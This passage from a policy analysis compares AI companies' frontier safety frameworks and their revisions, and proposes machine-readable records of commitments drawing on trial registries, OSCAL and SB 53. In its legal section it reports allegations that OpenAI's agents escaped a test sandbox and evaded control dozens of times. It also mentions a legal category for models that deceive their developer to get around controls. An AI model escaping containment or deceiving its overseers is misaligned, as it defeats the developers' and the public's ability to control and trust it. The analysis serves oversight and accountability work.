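| Threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Trigger | a model can substantially speed up progress (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates, or has done so | a model has substantially sped up progress from historical rates |
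| Review before deployment | Stage of use | general public release | any external release; for AI research capabilities, also large-scale internal use |
| Approval of the response plan | Who decides | governance bodies, with three councils named as examples | none stated |
| Framework as a whole | Exceptions | adoption may depend on whether other developers do the same | none stated |

The third row is a clear improvement, because the review now covers more uses. The second row is worse, and only partly because the "2x" is missing. In version 2.0, a model could reach the threshold if it was able to speed up research, even if nobody had used it that way. In version 3.0, the model reaches the threshold only after the acceleration has happened, which leaves less time to prepare safeguards.

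The first row matters less than it seems to, because Google DeepMind had said only that a response plan "may involve" a hold, so it could already have continued without one. Version 3.0 still requires an internal review before external release. It also sets conditions for when further development is acceptable, but Google DeepMind doesn't commit to stopping if a model doesn't meet those conditions.

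In the last row, Google DeepMind removed a broad exception to the whole framework, but version 3.0 partly keeps it in individual release decisions by letting the company weigh risk relative to competitors. A program would report only a deletion unless somebody linked the old record to the new one.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) followed in April and added a lower set of thresholds, called tracked capability levels, for risks that are significant but not yet severe. It also raised the recommended security for models that reach the misuse thresholds, with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. The company had said in version 3.0 that automated monitoring of a model's reasoning "may be applied" in risky internal uses, but in version 3.1 it says such safeguards "will be applied" if the risk from internal use would otherwise be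 unacceptable.

Google DeepMind had promised that the framework "will be updated at least once a year", but version 3.1 made a smaller, easily missed edit, changing "updated" to "reviewed". This may be sensible, because a good framework doesn't need an annual rewrite. But the new promise may be harder for outsiders to check, since a review that changes nothing may leave no public trace.

### Anthropic: the withdrawn promise to pause

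PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's original policy, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company can't keep up with its own safety procedures. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes this as a commitment to pause both development and deployment. In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced this commitment with one set of safeguards that Anthropic plans to adopt whatever its rivals do and a more ambitious set that it recommends for the whole industry.

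| Field | 2023 policy | Version 3.0, industry-wide safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Anthropic can't keep up with its safety procedures | Anthropic is confident that other relevant developers are following the recommendations |
| Required action | pause training of more powerful models | stay in line with the recommendations |

The new trigger depends on the conduct of other companies, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following the recommendations alone.

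Anthropic gave its reasons in a public announcement. It had found capability thresholds much more ambiguous than it expected. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests wasn't enough to show that the risk was high. Governments had also moved slowly, and the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited a RAND report that described the highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible". It said it could have defined the later safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

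Anthropic also cited competition, arguing that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who thought unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The argument about competition is plausible, but Anthropic could have foreseen it in 2023, and a promise to pause is most useful when pausing would hurt the company. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi says many outsiders who follow the company closely consider the revision a broken commitment. Anthropic's defence is that it changed the policy before it reached the higher levels, so it never failed to pause when the old text required it. Both sides could accept the same record and still disagree about whether a company may withdraw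 such a promise at all. With a field for how a commitment can be changed, such as "after six months' notice", readers would know in advance how much to rely on it.

A record of exceptions would also have made the 2026 revision less surprising, because it would have shown that the commitment already depended partly on competitors. The 2025 policy included an exception for a rival's conduct, although Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 that its previous policy applied "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same".

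Anthropic added some promises that are easier to check. It will publish a risk report every three to six months, and outside experts will review the reports in certain circumstances. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals and grades its own progress, but it says these goals are not "hard commitments". Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026. The July version still has separate sections for industry-wide recommendations and for commitments that depend on competitors.

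### Reasons for a change

Comparing records shows which fields changed, but not why. xAI's August 2025 framework doesn't mention that the February draft had firmer wording, so readers can't tell whether xAI's lawyers wanted more freedom or its staff thought immediate notification would sometimes be a mistake.

Google DeepMind (2025) gave a general reason for the changes, saying it had "sharpened" its threshold definitions to identify the most critical threats. That could explain much of the rewording, but it doesn't explain why the company removed "2x", since a number is normally more precise than "substantially".

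Each changed record should include its own reason for the change, because a company that writes one announcement for a whole revision can leave out the changes that are hardest to justify. California already requires large developers to publish a justification for material changes to their frameworks. The record of a deleted commitment should also list any document it was moved to. Anthropic, for example, puts some legal requirements in a separate document, so a clause that disappears from its main policy may still apply.

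### Sixteen companies' promises to the White House

In 2023, the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect unreleased model weights and report on safety. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence of whether the companies had kept these promises, whereas SaferAI had scored what companies wrote in their frameworks.

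The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators and looked for evidence in what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. For each indicator, a company got one point if the evidence was sufficient and zero if it wasn't. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole team discussed any disagreements.

The average score was 52%, and OpenAI had the highest at 83%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 got zero. That commitment had three indicators:

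- the company describes its cybersecurity for model weights
- it has a programme for detecting insider threats
- it limits access to the weights to people who need it

The sixteen companies could earn 48 points between them, and their average of 17% means they earned eight. Wang and colleagues found that only Anthropic indicated it had an insider threat programme.

These scores don't prove that the other companies had poor security. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, so a company could protect its weights well, disclose nothing about it and score zero. The researchers counted missing information against companies because the companies had made their promises publicly and controlled what they disclosed. Otherwise, the safest way for a company to avoid a low score would be to publish nothing.

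Describing security in detail could help attackers, but at least one company met each of the three indicators, so some disclosure must be possible. A record could also distinguish "not kept" from "no public evidence", both of which the study scored as zero. Readers could then decide how much to hold a company's silence against it.

The vague wording of the commitments caused more trouble. The companies promised to "empower" their trust and safety teams, but the White House didn't define what this meant, so Wang and colleagues had to invent a test. A company passed if it identified such a team and its documents indicated that the team had enough resources or the authority to act on risks. Only Google and Inflection passed. Another researcher could reasonably have chosen an easier test, which would have given a very different result.

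"Protecting children" was just as hard to score. Meta got the point for working with two child protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. The researchers credited constructive steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the commitment. The two scorers initially agreed on 76% of their decisions, and the team attributed much of the disagreement to ambiguous commitments.

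Some high scores are also misleading. The companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated sound and images, but half of them passed automatically because they didn't make models that produce either. A "not applicable" value would have kept those companies out of the average.

Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company has fulfilled them. The evidence field in a structured record is meant for this. With such a field, the White House and the companies would have had to agree in 2023 on what counted as empowering a team, instead of leaving researchers to decide two years later.

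### Tracking the Seoul deadline

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, held in Paris in February 2025. A researcher can track this promise with only a list of signatories, a date and links to any published frameworks. METR keeps such a list, and the Midas Project built a site called Seoul Tracker that also graded the frameworks.

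In late 2025, METR's list showed nothing published by Mistral AI, Zhipu AI, MiniMax, 01.AI, Inflection AI or the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. Identifying these developers did not require interpreting a vague phrase.

A yes-or-no tracker can give too much credit, though. xAI published its draft in time to be counted, but the draft applied to no model that existed or was in development. xAI said in the draft that it planned to release an updated version within three months. *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* (Çelebi, 2025) reports that the Midas Project noticed xAI had missed the resulting deadline of 10 May. The new version arrived on 20 August, about three months late. "We plan to" is weaker than "we will", so xAI could argue that it had broken no promise, but outsiders could see the delay because xAI had given a timeframe.

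### What clinical trial registries can detect

Medical researchers have much more experience with dated public promises. A drug company that runs ten trials and publishes only the three that went well can make a useless drug look effective. To prevent this, researchers register a trial in a public database before it starts and state what they will measure. American law also requires the sponsors of many trials to post results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of the primary completion date, when researchers collect the last data for their main outcome.

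The FDAAA TrialsTracker, which Ben Goldacre's team at Oxford launched in 2018, uses these entries to find late results:

1. It downloads the registry's data and selects the trials that the law covers.
2. It adds a year to each trial's primary completion date.
3. It checks whether the sponsor has submitted results or has permission to delay.
4. It lists the overdue trials by sponsor, along with the fines that the government could have imposed.

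*Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) used this method on 4,209 trials that were due to report. Sponsors had submitted results on time for 1,722 of the trials (41%), and on time or late for 2,686 (64%).

Public exposure alone doesn't seem to have made much difference. The compliance rate had not improved since July 2018, even though anyone could look up the overdue trials. The law allows fines of more than $10,000 a day, but the government had not imposed any by the time of the study. The US Food and Drug Administration has had more success with warning letters. It had sent only a few dozen by 2021, but most sponsors that received one then submitted their results.

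Similarly, universities in Britain improved their reporting considerably after a parliamentary committee used data from a related European tracker to press them about missing results. Public lists seem to work best when someone with authority over the people listed uses them.

Researchers who report on time can still mislead readers by changing what they measure. A team might register a trial of whether a drug prevents heart attacks, find that it doesn't, and publish a paper about its effect on blood pressure. This is called outcome switching. In the COMPare project, Goldacre and colleagues looked for it by checking every trial published in five leading medical journals over six weeks, starting in October 2015.

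| Result | Trials or letters |
|---|---|
| Trials checked | 67 |
| Trials with discrepancies serious enough for a correction letter | 58 (87%) |
| Letters that the journals published | 23 of 58 (40%) |
| Median delay before publication | 99 days |

Each paper also included an average of about five outcomes that the researchers had added without saying so. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* published none of the letters, so most readers of those papers would never have learned about the discrepancies.

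A program can compare two dates, but COMPare had to compare outcomes by hand because researchers describe them in free text. Somebody has to decide whether "heart attacks within a year" in the registry is the same outcome as "cardiac events at 12 months" in the paper. Software could do this reliably only if outcomes had defined values and fixed codes.

Still, registration may have changed what researchers report. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) studied large heart disease trials funded by the American government. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, when registration became standard, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published afterwards, two (8%) did. Medical practice also changed over those years, so registration may explain only part of the drop. But researchers who have publicly named their main outcome are less free to switch to a more favourable one later.

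The same software could easily track some AI commitments. Anthropic promises a risk report every three to six months, so a program could add six months to the date of the last report and raise an alert if no new one has appeared by then. Outcome switching is a risk too, because a developer could see a worrying result and decide that a different test was more relevant. If it registered its tests and pass marks before training finished, outsiders could see whether it changed them afterwards. Tests become outdated, so the developer should be free to replace one, but the old entry should stay visible and the new one should include the reason for the change.

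### Linking a promise to its evidence

A registry can show that a result is missing, but checking a safety commitment also requires linking what the developer promised to what it built and how well that worked. Computer security has a format for this, the Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released the first full version in 2021. Government agencies and their suppliers can use it to describe a computer system's security in linked, machine-readable files.

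Suppose a developer adopted xAI's 2025 limit on restricted biology and chemistry questions. Its test uses 600 questions, so the model has to answer fewer than 30. In this invented example, the model answers 42:

| Link in the chain | What OSCAL records | The safety commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | a security control with a fixed identifier | answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions |
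| Implementation | how a particular system meets that control, and who is responsible | refusal training and a filter on users' questions |
| Test result | what the assessor found, with the status "satisfied" or "not satisfied" | 42 of 600 answered (7%); not satisfied |
| Open defect | the weakness, the planned fix and its deadline | the filter misses questions in some languages; fix due by 1 March |

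Each entry lists the identifiers of the entries it depends on. An auditor can follow these links from the open defect back to the promise it affects, and a program can list every requirement that has no test result. The program could also find defects whose deadlines have passed, much as the TrialsTracker finds overdue trials.

xAI's chain had a gap at the third link. xAI published the limit and described its filters, but the LessWrong post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* pointed out that it didn't say whether it had met the limit. The post also called the thresholds "near-meaningless". Under xAI's other limit, a model that gave dishonest answers 49% of the time would pass, and its OSCAL file could still be complete and accurate. Somebody other than the developer has to judge whether a standard is any good, because the format can only show whether the developer met it.

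OSCAL also distinguishes between safeguards that are "planned", "partial" and "implemented". With these labels, xAI's change from intending to secure its models to having secured them would have appeared as a single changed value. OSCAL has a "not applicable" label too, which Wang and colleagues needed for companies that don't generate images.

OSCAL's usefulness depends on who fills in the test results. Suppliers to the American government usually need an independent assessor, and an official has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable before an agency uses the system. Most AI developers test their own models and make this decision themselves. If they adopted OSCAL without outside assessors, they would mainly be publishing their own opinions in a more structured format.

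The format could help developers report on the security of their model weights without publishing details that would help an attacker. A developer could give the full file to an outside assessor and publish only the status of each requirement, the date of the last test and the number of overdue defects. Outsiders could then see that the developer has an insider threat programme and that an independent assessor has tested it, without learning how to get around it.

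## What the law can do with a structured promise

A developer that breaks a voluntary promise usually risks only its reputation. A government can penalise it only under a law that requires the company to keep the promise or one that forbids misleading people. California has both, and in November 2026 it sued OpenAI, partly for misleading the public. Structured records would help with parts of such a case, mainly by showing what the company had promised and when.

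### What SB 53 requires

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, puts most of its duties on "large frontier developers". Such a company has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, or has started to, and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), it has to:

- publish a safety framework and follow it
- publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification
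- report, when it releases a new model, on its risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took to fulfil the framework
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about its compliance

A violation can cost up to $1 million, depending on how severe it is, and only the attorney general can bring the case.

The framework has to describe the company's approach to ten topics, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, internal use and security for model weights. The company decides what to promise on each one. It could cover outside assessment by explaining that it rarely uses outsiders. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project told Forlini and a colleague that companies had to follow their own rules, but that it was "totally up to them to choose what the rules are".

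The law exempts a company from liability for a misleading statement if the statement was reasonable at the time and made in good faith, but it doesn't exempt a failure to follow the framework. In a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, a company that sincerely believed its reading of a clause might therefore avoid liability for claiming that it had complied, but still be liable for failing to comply.

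The law standardizes only the topics that safety frameworks must cover, much like the Frontier Model Forum's five headings. It doesn't set an order, a file format or a meaning for words like "will" and "may". The legislature called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" in the law's opening findings, but Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* goes too far in describing the law as requiring "standardized safety frameworks".

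Other parts of SB 53 list specific items to report, much as a form does. Every report on a new model must give seven basic facts, such as the release date and the languages the model supports. A safety incident report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use. California's Office of Emergency Services runs the reporting system, so it could probably turn these items into fields on its own. But the law gives the office no express power to set a format for frameworks, and requiring one would probably take an amendment.

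SB 53 also doesn't define what counts as one violation. If the Midas Project is right that OpenAI left out four required risk tiers for each of three models, a court could count one violation for not following the framework, three (one per model) or twelve (one per missing tier). The maximum penalty would be $1 million, $3 million or $12 million, respectively. Records would support a count of twelve, because OpenAI could have assigned one tier and not another, so each belongs in its own record. Developers might then prefer to write fewer, broader records.

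### Rules in New York, Illinois and the European Union

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al.) says that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, will also require large developers to publish their safety frameworks.

The European Union's AI Act requires the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and signing the code of practice is one way to show that they comply.

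| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who enforces | attorney general | attorney general, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services | European Commission, through its AI Office |

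The European fine is much larger for big companies. One with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of €300 million.

The code has already produced some shared vocabulary. Its signatories have to consider four categories of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI uses the same four categories in its Frontier Governance Framework. The code also calls for measurable risk tiers within each category, but developers define the tiers themselves, so two companies' tiers may not match.

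European regulators have also shown they are willing to write a standard disclosure form. The AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data using an AI Office template, which the Commission issued in July 2025. California's similar disclosure law, AB 2013, requires a "high-level summary" of training data. LawAI, a legal research institute, notes that the law doesn't specify how detailed the summary must be and that the attorney general has issued no guidance. Two companies could therefore both comply and still publish summaries that can't be compared.

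The Commission has also published a template for reporting serious incidents. Neither European template covers the commitments in a safety framework, but a template for those could follow the same model.

### Broken promises as deception

In the United States, a company can face legal action over a promise that no law required it to make. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against "deceptive" business practices. It considers a statement deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is important enough to affect their choices.

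The FTC has often applied this rule to privacy promises. In 1998, the web host GeoCities settled charges that it had disclosed members' personal information after telling them it wouldn't do so without permission. In 2012, Google agreed to pay $22.5 million for getting around cookie blocking in Apple's Safari browser. It had told Safari users that the browser's default settings would block its tracking cookies.

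Google's P3P policy was also meaningless, yet by June 2012 no regulator had publicly acted over any P3P policy. Part of the reason may be that Google's statement about Safari was in English on a page users could read, whereas hardly anyone ever saw a P3P code. It's harder to argue that a code misled consumers who didn't know it existed. A safety record that only software reads could have the same weakness, so developers should also publish a version people can read.

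The argument is easier to make if a particular buyer relied on the record. American defence contractors have to score their own cybersecurity and enter the result in a government database. One of them, MORSECORP, reported a score of 104 out of 110. An outside consultant later put the score at −142, and the company took almost a year to correct the entry. In 2025, it agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle claims that it had defrauded the government, including one over the false score. That single number was enough to create legal risk because the government used it when buying from the company.

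Deception law has limits that would also apply to AI developers:

- The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It obtains an order and can seek penalties if the company breaks it. Google paid in 2012 because it was already under an order about an earlier product.
- A statement of fact, such as "we monitor all internal use", is easier to prove false than "we aim to monitor internal use". A company can sincerely aim to do something and fail.
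- A company can withdraw a promise openly before acting against it, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. SB 53 allows this too, provided the company publishes the change and justifies it.

A record would show which kind of statement the company had made. If the firmness field contained "aims to", a lawyer would know early that the case was weak.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the case rests on two older laws. One is the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the other covers public nuisances. Florida had sued OpenAI in June. Its claims include deceptive trade practices, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes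 the first state to sue OpenAI*, but that case is mainly about harm to ChatGPT's users.

Much of California's argument is about deception. In the complaint, the Attorney General contrasts OpenAI's assurances of robust monitoring and secure test environments with what its agents did. In the opening paragraphs, the Attorney General accuses OpenAI of breaking "its own internal policies" but doesn't name either of the company's frameworks. California could still bring SB 53 into the case, because the ban on "unlawful" practices lets a plaintiff rely on violations of other laws.

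OpenAI rejects the accusation. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit seems to single the company out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since the attack (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

The state might prefer the older laws because SB 53 provides only for fines, and the state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the alleged violations. SB 53's duty to report incidents also seems not to have applied. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the duty mostly covers incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm.

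The law does have one category that requires no injury, which covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. But it excludes behaviour in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED took this to exclude OpenAI's test, but even a statutory definition can be ambiguous when something unexpected happens. A lawyer could argue that the exclusion doesn't apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. The state would still have to show that the models had deceived OpenAI.

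The Unfair Competition Law caps fines at $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so the total depends on how many violations a court counts. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both defendants, the fines could reach $400,000.

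Courts can also count each misleading communication as a violation, which makes penalties add up much faster. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson under this law and a related one for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants.

If California wins, records could help the court write its order. The order would be much easier to enforce if it named the models covered, the required safeguards, the deadline and the evidence OpenAI had to submit. If it only said to "test models safely", the parties would argue again, this time about what that means.

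No state action under SB 53 appears to have become public by early December 2026. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation warned in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. It expected enforcement to depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The allegations against OpenAI have so far fit that expectation, since a nonprofit made them after reading the company's published documents.

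### What a record would help to prove

To show that a developer broke its own framework, the attorney general has to establish several facts. The missing risk tiers would be a fairly easy case. It would be much harder to prove that a company broke a promise to have "sufficient" safeguards against a model escaping:

| What the state has to show | Missing risk tiers | Insufficient safeguards |
|---|---|---|
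| The company made the promise | the record gives the wording, version and date | the same |
| The promise applied | the trigger is a new model, and release dates are public | the trigger may depend on what the model could do, which takes testing |
| No exception applied | the record lists the exceptions | the same, but the facts behind an exception may be secret |
| The company didn't do what it promised | the tiers are missing from the published report | the state needs logs, test results or testimony, and a standard for "sufficient" |

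In the first case, a good record and the company's published reports might be almost all the evidence the state needs, but in the second, the record would only narrow the dispute.

Getting evidence from inside a company can be difficult even with legal powers. Bonta's office served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September. The state complains that it got back "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages. A record of OpenAI's promises could have made the request more specific if OpenAI had already named the evidence it would keep for each safeguard, though the record wouldn't have produced the missing logs.

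Dated records could also help investigators. SB 53 requires companies to publish a changed framework, but doesn't explicitly require them to keep the old version online. Someone investigating an incident that happened in July needs the text that applied then. A public archive of dated records would provide it and show whether the company had weakened the promise shortly before the incident.

Employees could also use the records. SB 53 protects staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the attorney general that their company has violated the law. An engineer might know that a monitoring system was switched off without knowing whether the company had promised to keep it on. Searching the records for that promise would be quicker and safer than asking the legal department.

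When a large developer releases a model, the law already requires it to summarise the steps it took to fulfil its framework, which is close to a record of fulfilment. If every commitment had an identifier, the company could write one line for each, stating whether it applied to the model and where to find the evidence. OpenAI's missing tiers would then have been obvious on the day of each release.

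### When the record and the prose conflict

Suppose a developer's framework requires a safeguard before external release, but its record lists the deadline as "before internal use". The company then uses the model internally for two months without the safeguard. Whether it broke its promise depends on which text prevails:

| Rule | Did the company break its promise? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
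| The prose prevails | no | buyers and regulators can't rely on the records |
| The record prevails | yes | a coding mistake can create an obligation that nobody intended |
| The stricter text prevails | yes | it isn't always clear which text is stricter |

SB 53 has no rule for structured records of safety commitments. It defines a framework broadly, as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risk, so a record that a company published as part of its framework could plausibly be included. A record that an outside researcher wrote would not bind the company.

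If the two texts conflict, the company could also be liable for a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. It would have a defence if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. That defence seems fair for a typing error, but less so if the company left the error in place after someone pointed it out.

If the prose and the structured record conflict, the best rule is probably that the stricter text prevails, because a developer then couldn't gain from the mismatch. This works well when the two texts have different deadlines, or when one uses "must" and the other "may". It doesn't work if the prose refers to novices and the record to people with few resources, because neither threshold is clearly stricter. For those cases, the developer should have to say in advance which text governs.

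Developers would also need some time to correct mistakes, or their lawyers would advise them not to publish records. When the SEC introduced XBRL tags, it similarly limited a company's liability for tagging errors for roughly the first two years, if the company had tried in good faith to get the tags right and corrected any errors promptly.

A simpler solution is to keep a single text, as the SEC did when it moved the tags into the accounts. A developer could likewise tag the sentence containing a promise, so that the record and the prose share the same words. It could still choose the wrong value for a field, but anyone reading the sentence would see the value next to it.

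The same question comes up when a company has more than one document. OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53, as Forlini and her colleague reported, but its Preparedness Framework remains in force. A court might decide that only the newer framework is legally binding, or that the older one is too because the newer one builds on it. Each record should state whether the company is making the promise under a particular law. Anthropic would have to answer the same question because it also has a separate compliance document.

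### Who could require a format

California is the American state most likely to act. In *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, September 2026), Governor Gavin Newsom asked for advice on several changes to the law, including outside verification of developers' frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments.

The resulting report, published in November, recommends that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies instead of leaving this to the companies, according to Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). It also recommends independent testing throughout development and a state power to shut down dangerous models in an emergency. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to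 move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January. A bill that amended SB 53 could easily include a format for frameworks, although the summary of the recommendations doesn't mention one.

Two new California laws may offer an earlier opening. SB 813 sets up a system for certifying independent verification organisations, which assess AI models for safety risks. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors, who check whether models comply with state law. Given a record of a company's promise, an auditor would check whether the company kept the promise, and a verifier would check whether the result was safe.

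The state has to publish its criteria for verifiers by 1 May 2027. Those criteria could require every verifier to report findings in the same format, with the same names for risks and safeguards. Otherwise each verifier may develop its own terms, particularly because an option in the executive order would let verifiers decide which standards are adequate. Verification also has problems that a shared format wouldn't fix. *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026) reported that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits while lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls.

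An American law that required a format could face a challenge under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make companies speak. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, is already suing over one disclosure law, AB 2013. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear an appeals court ruling could undermine other disclosure laws.

An earlier case suggests that fixed categories carry extra legal risk. A California law required social media companies to report whether and how their rules defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation. In 2024, a federal appeals court found that this part of the law probably violated the First Amendment because it made companies take a position on controversial subjects. A field for "deadline" or "who decides" is much less controversial than a definition of hate speech, but a field that required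 a company to rate its own models as "dangerous" would be easier to challenge in court.

The EU's AI Office is probably best placed to introduce a shared format. It already receives frameworks from the code's signatories, and it has experience with templates. It could start with a voluntary template and ask companies to fill it in whenever they update their frameworks. Most leading developers sell in Europe, so they might use the European format in their American documents too, much as OpenAI's new framework covers both European and American rules.

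The nearest deadlines are for carrying out the Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in December that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of that month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

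The companies' auditors will need criteria, so the January standards could give each control a name, a definition and a code. All six companies would then work from the same list. The accord has no penalties of its own, but a company that falsely claimed to follow it might face a deception claim. Auditors may report only to the company or the government, in which case a common list would help the auditors but not the public.

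Congress could override all of this with a federal law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes state laws as useful test beds for one. Even then, Congress could copy a format that had worked in California.

### Mandatory standards and common terms

If governments set the rules, the wording of companies' voluntary promises may not matter much. Once every developer has to meet the same security standard, nobody needs to compare twelve descriptions of security, just as diners rely on the law, not on restaurants' promises, to protect them from salmonella. ARI proposes that the federal government hold every covered developer's framework to minimum standards that define what is adequate, with independent checks. California's recommendations take a similar approach.

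A vocabulary can show that a company promised very little, but a minimum standard can make it do more. If officials and safety groups had time for only one, they should choose the standard.

But someone writing a standard has to define its terms as well, and existing definitions differ a lot. SB 53, xAI's 2025 framework and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework each have a figure for serious harm:

| Definition | People harmed | Damage |
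|---|---|---|
| SB 53's "catastrophic risk" | more than 50 killed or seriously injured | more than $1 billion |
| xAI's limit for misuse | more than 100 killed | more than $1 billion |
| OpenAI's "severe harm" | thousands killed or gravely injured | hundreds of billions of dollars |

An attack that killed 80 people would be catastrophic under SB 53, but below the number of deaths in both companies' definitions. A regulator who asked all the developers how they handle "catastrophic risk" could get answers about very different events. With a shared vocabulary, each company could keep its own definition but would have to answer the regulator in the regulator's terms.

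Minimum standards would also leave some promises to compare, because developers could still go beyond them, for example by testing more often or publishing more results. Standards take time to write and tend to cover known risks first, so voluntary promises may remain the only protection against newer risks for a while. If California adopts a baseline in 2027, a record could cite it by its code and list only what the developer promises beyond it. Such records would be much shorter than today's frameworks, and readers could immediately see which companies had promised nothing extra.

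## How a standard form can reward box-ticking

A developer could fill in every field of a record truthfully and still do less for safety than it would have without the form. This is harder to catch than the faulty P3P codes because every entry is true. It could happen in at least five ways. No standard form exists yet, but parts of today's frameworks show how each might work.

### Five ways to satisfy the form

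Companies have little reason to give more than the weakest answer the form accepts. Microsoft promised in 2025 to discuss every six months how its framework might need to improve, but in February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months. Zhu found that Microsoft had explained the change in its changelog as an adjustment "to align with regulatory obligations". The EU's code requires an assessment at least every twelve months, so Microsoft had lowered its promise to the legal minimum. Cereal makers in Chile similarly cut sugar only to just below the limit that triggers a warning.

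A promise can also disappear because the form has no place for it. Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards but didn't yet have a clear threshold. It then dropped the promise without mentioning the change in its account of the revision. No form was involved, but a form with no place for the promise would have made its removal even easier to miss. The illustrative vocabulary in this reference, for example, has values for running a test or publishing a report, but none for keeping a list of open questions.

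Copying standard wording lets a company sound careful without deciding anything. In June 2026, xAI replaced its numerical limit on dishonest answers with criteria for acceptable risk "incorporating a margin of security". OpenAI promises "appropriate safety margins" in its Frontier Governance Framework. Both phrases resemble the EU code's language, and neither company says how large its margin is. Companies can also copy the sample framework that METR (2025) released into the public domain, though there's no evidence that anyone has done so without adopting the practices it describes.

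Precise promises are easier to enforce, so a developer may make fewer of them or avoid triggering the ones it has made. GovAI reports that Anthropic gave this as one justification for its 2026 policy revision. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a higher threshold could have forced the company to adopt very costly safeguards or even pause, so it had an incentive not to make that declaration.

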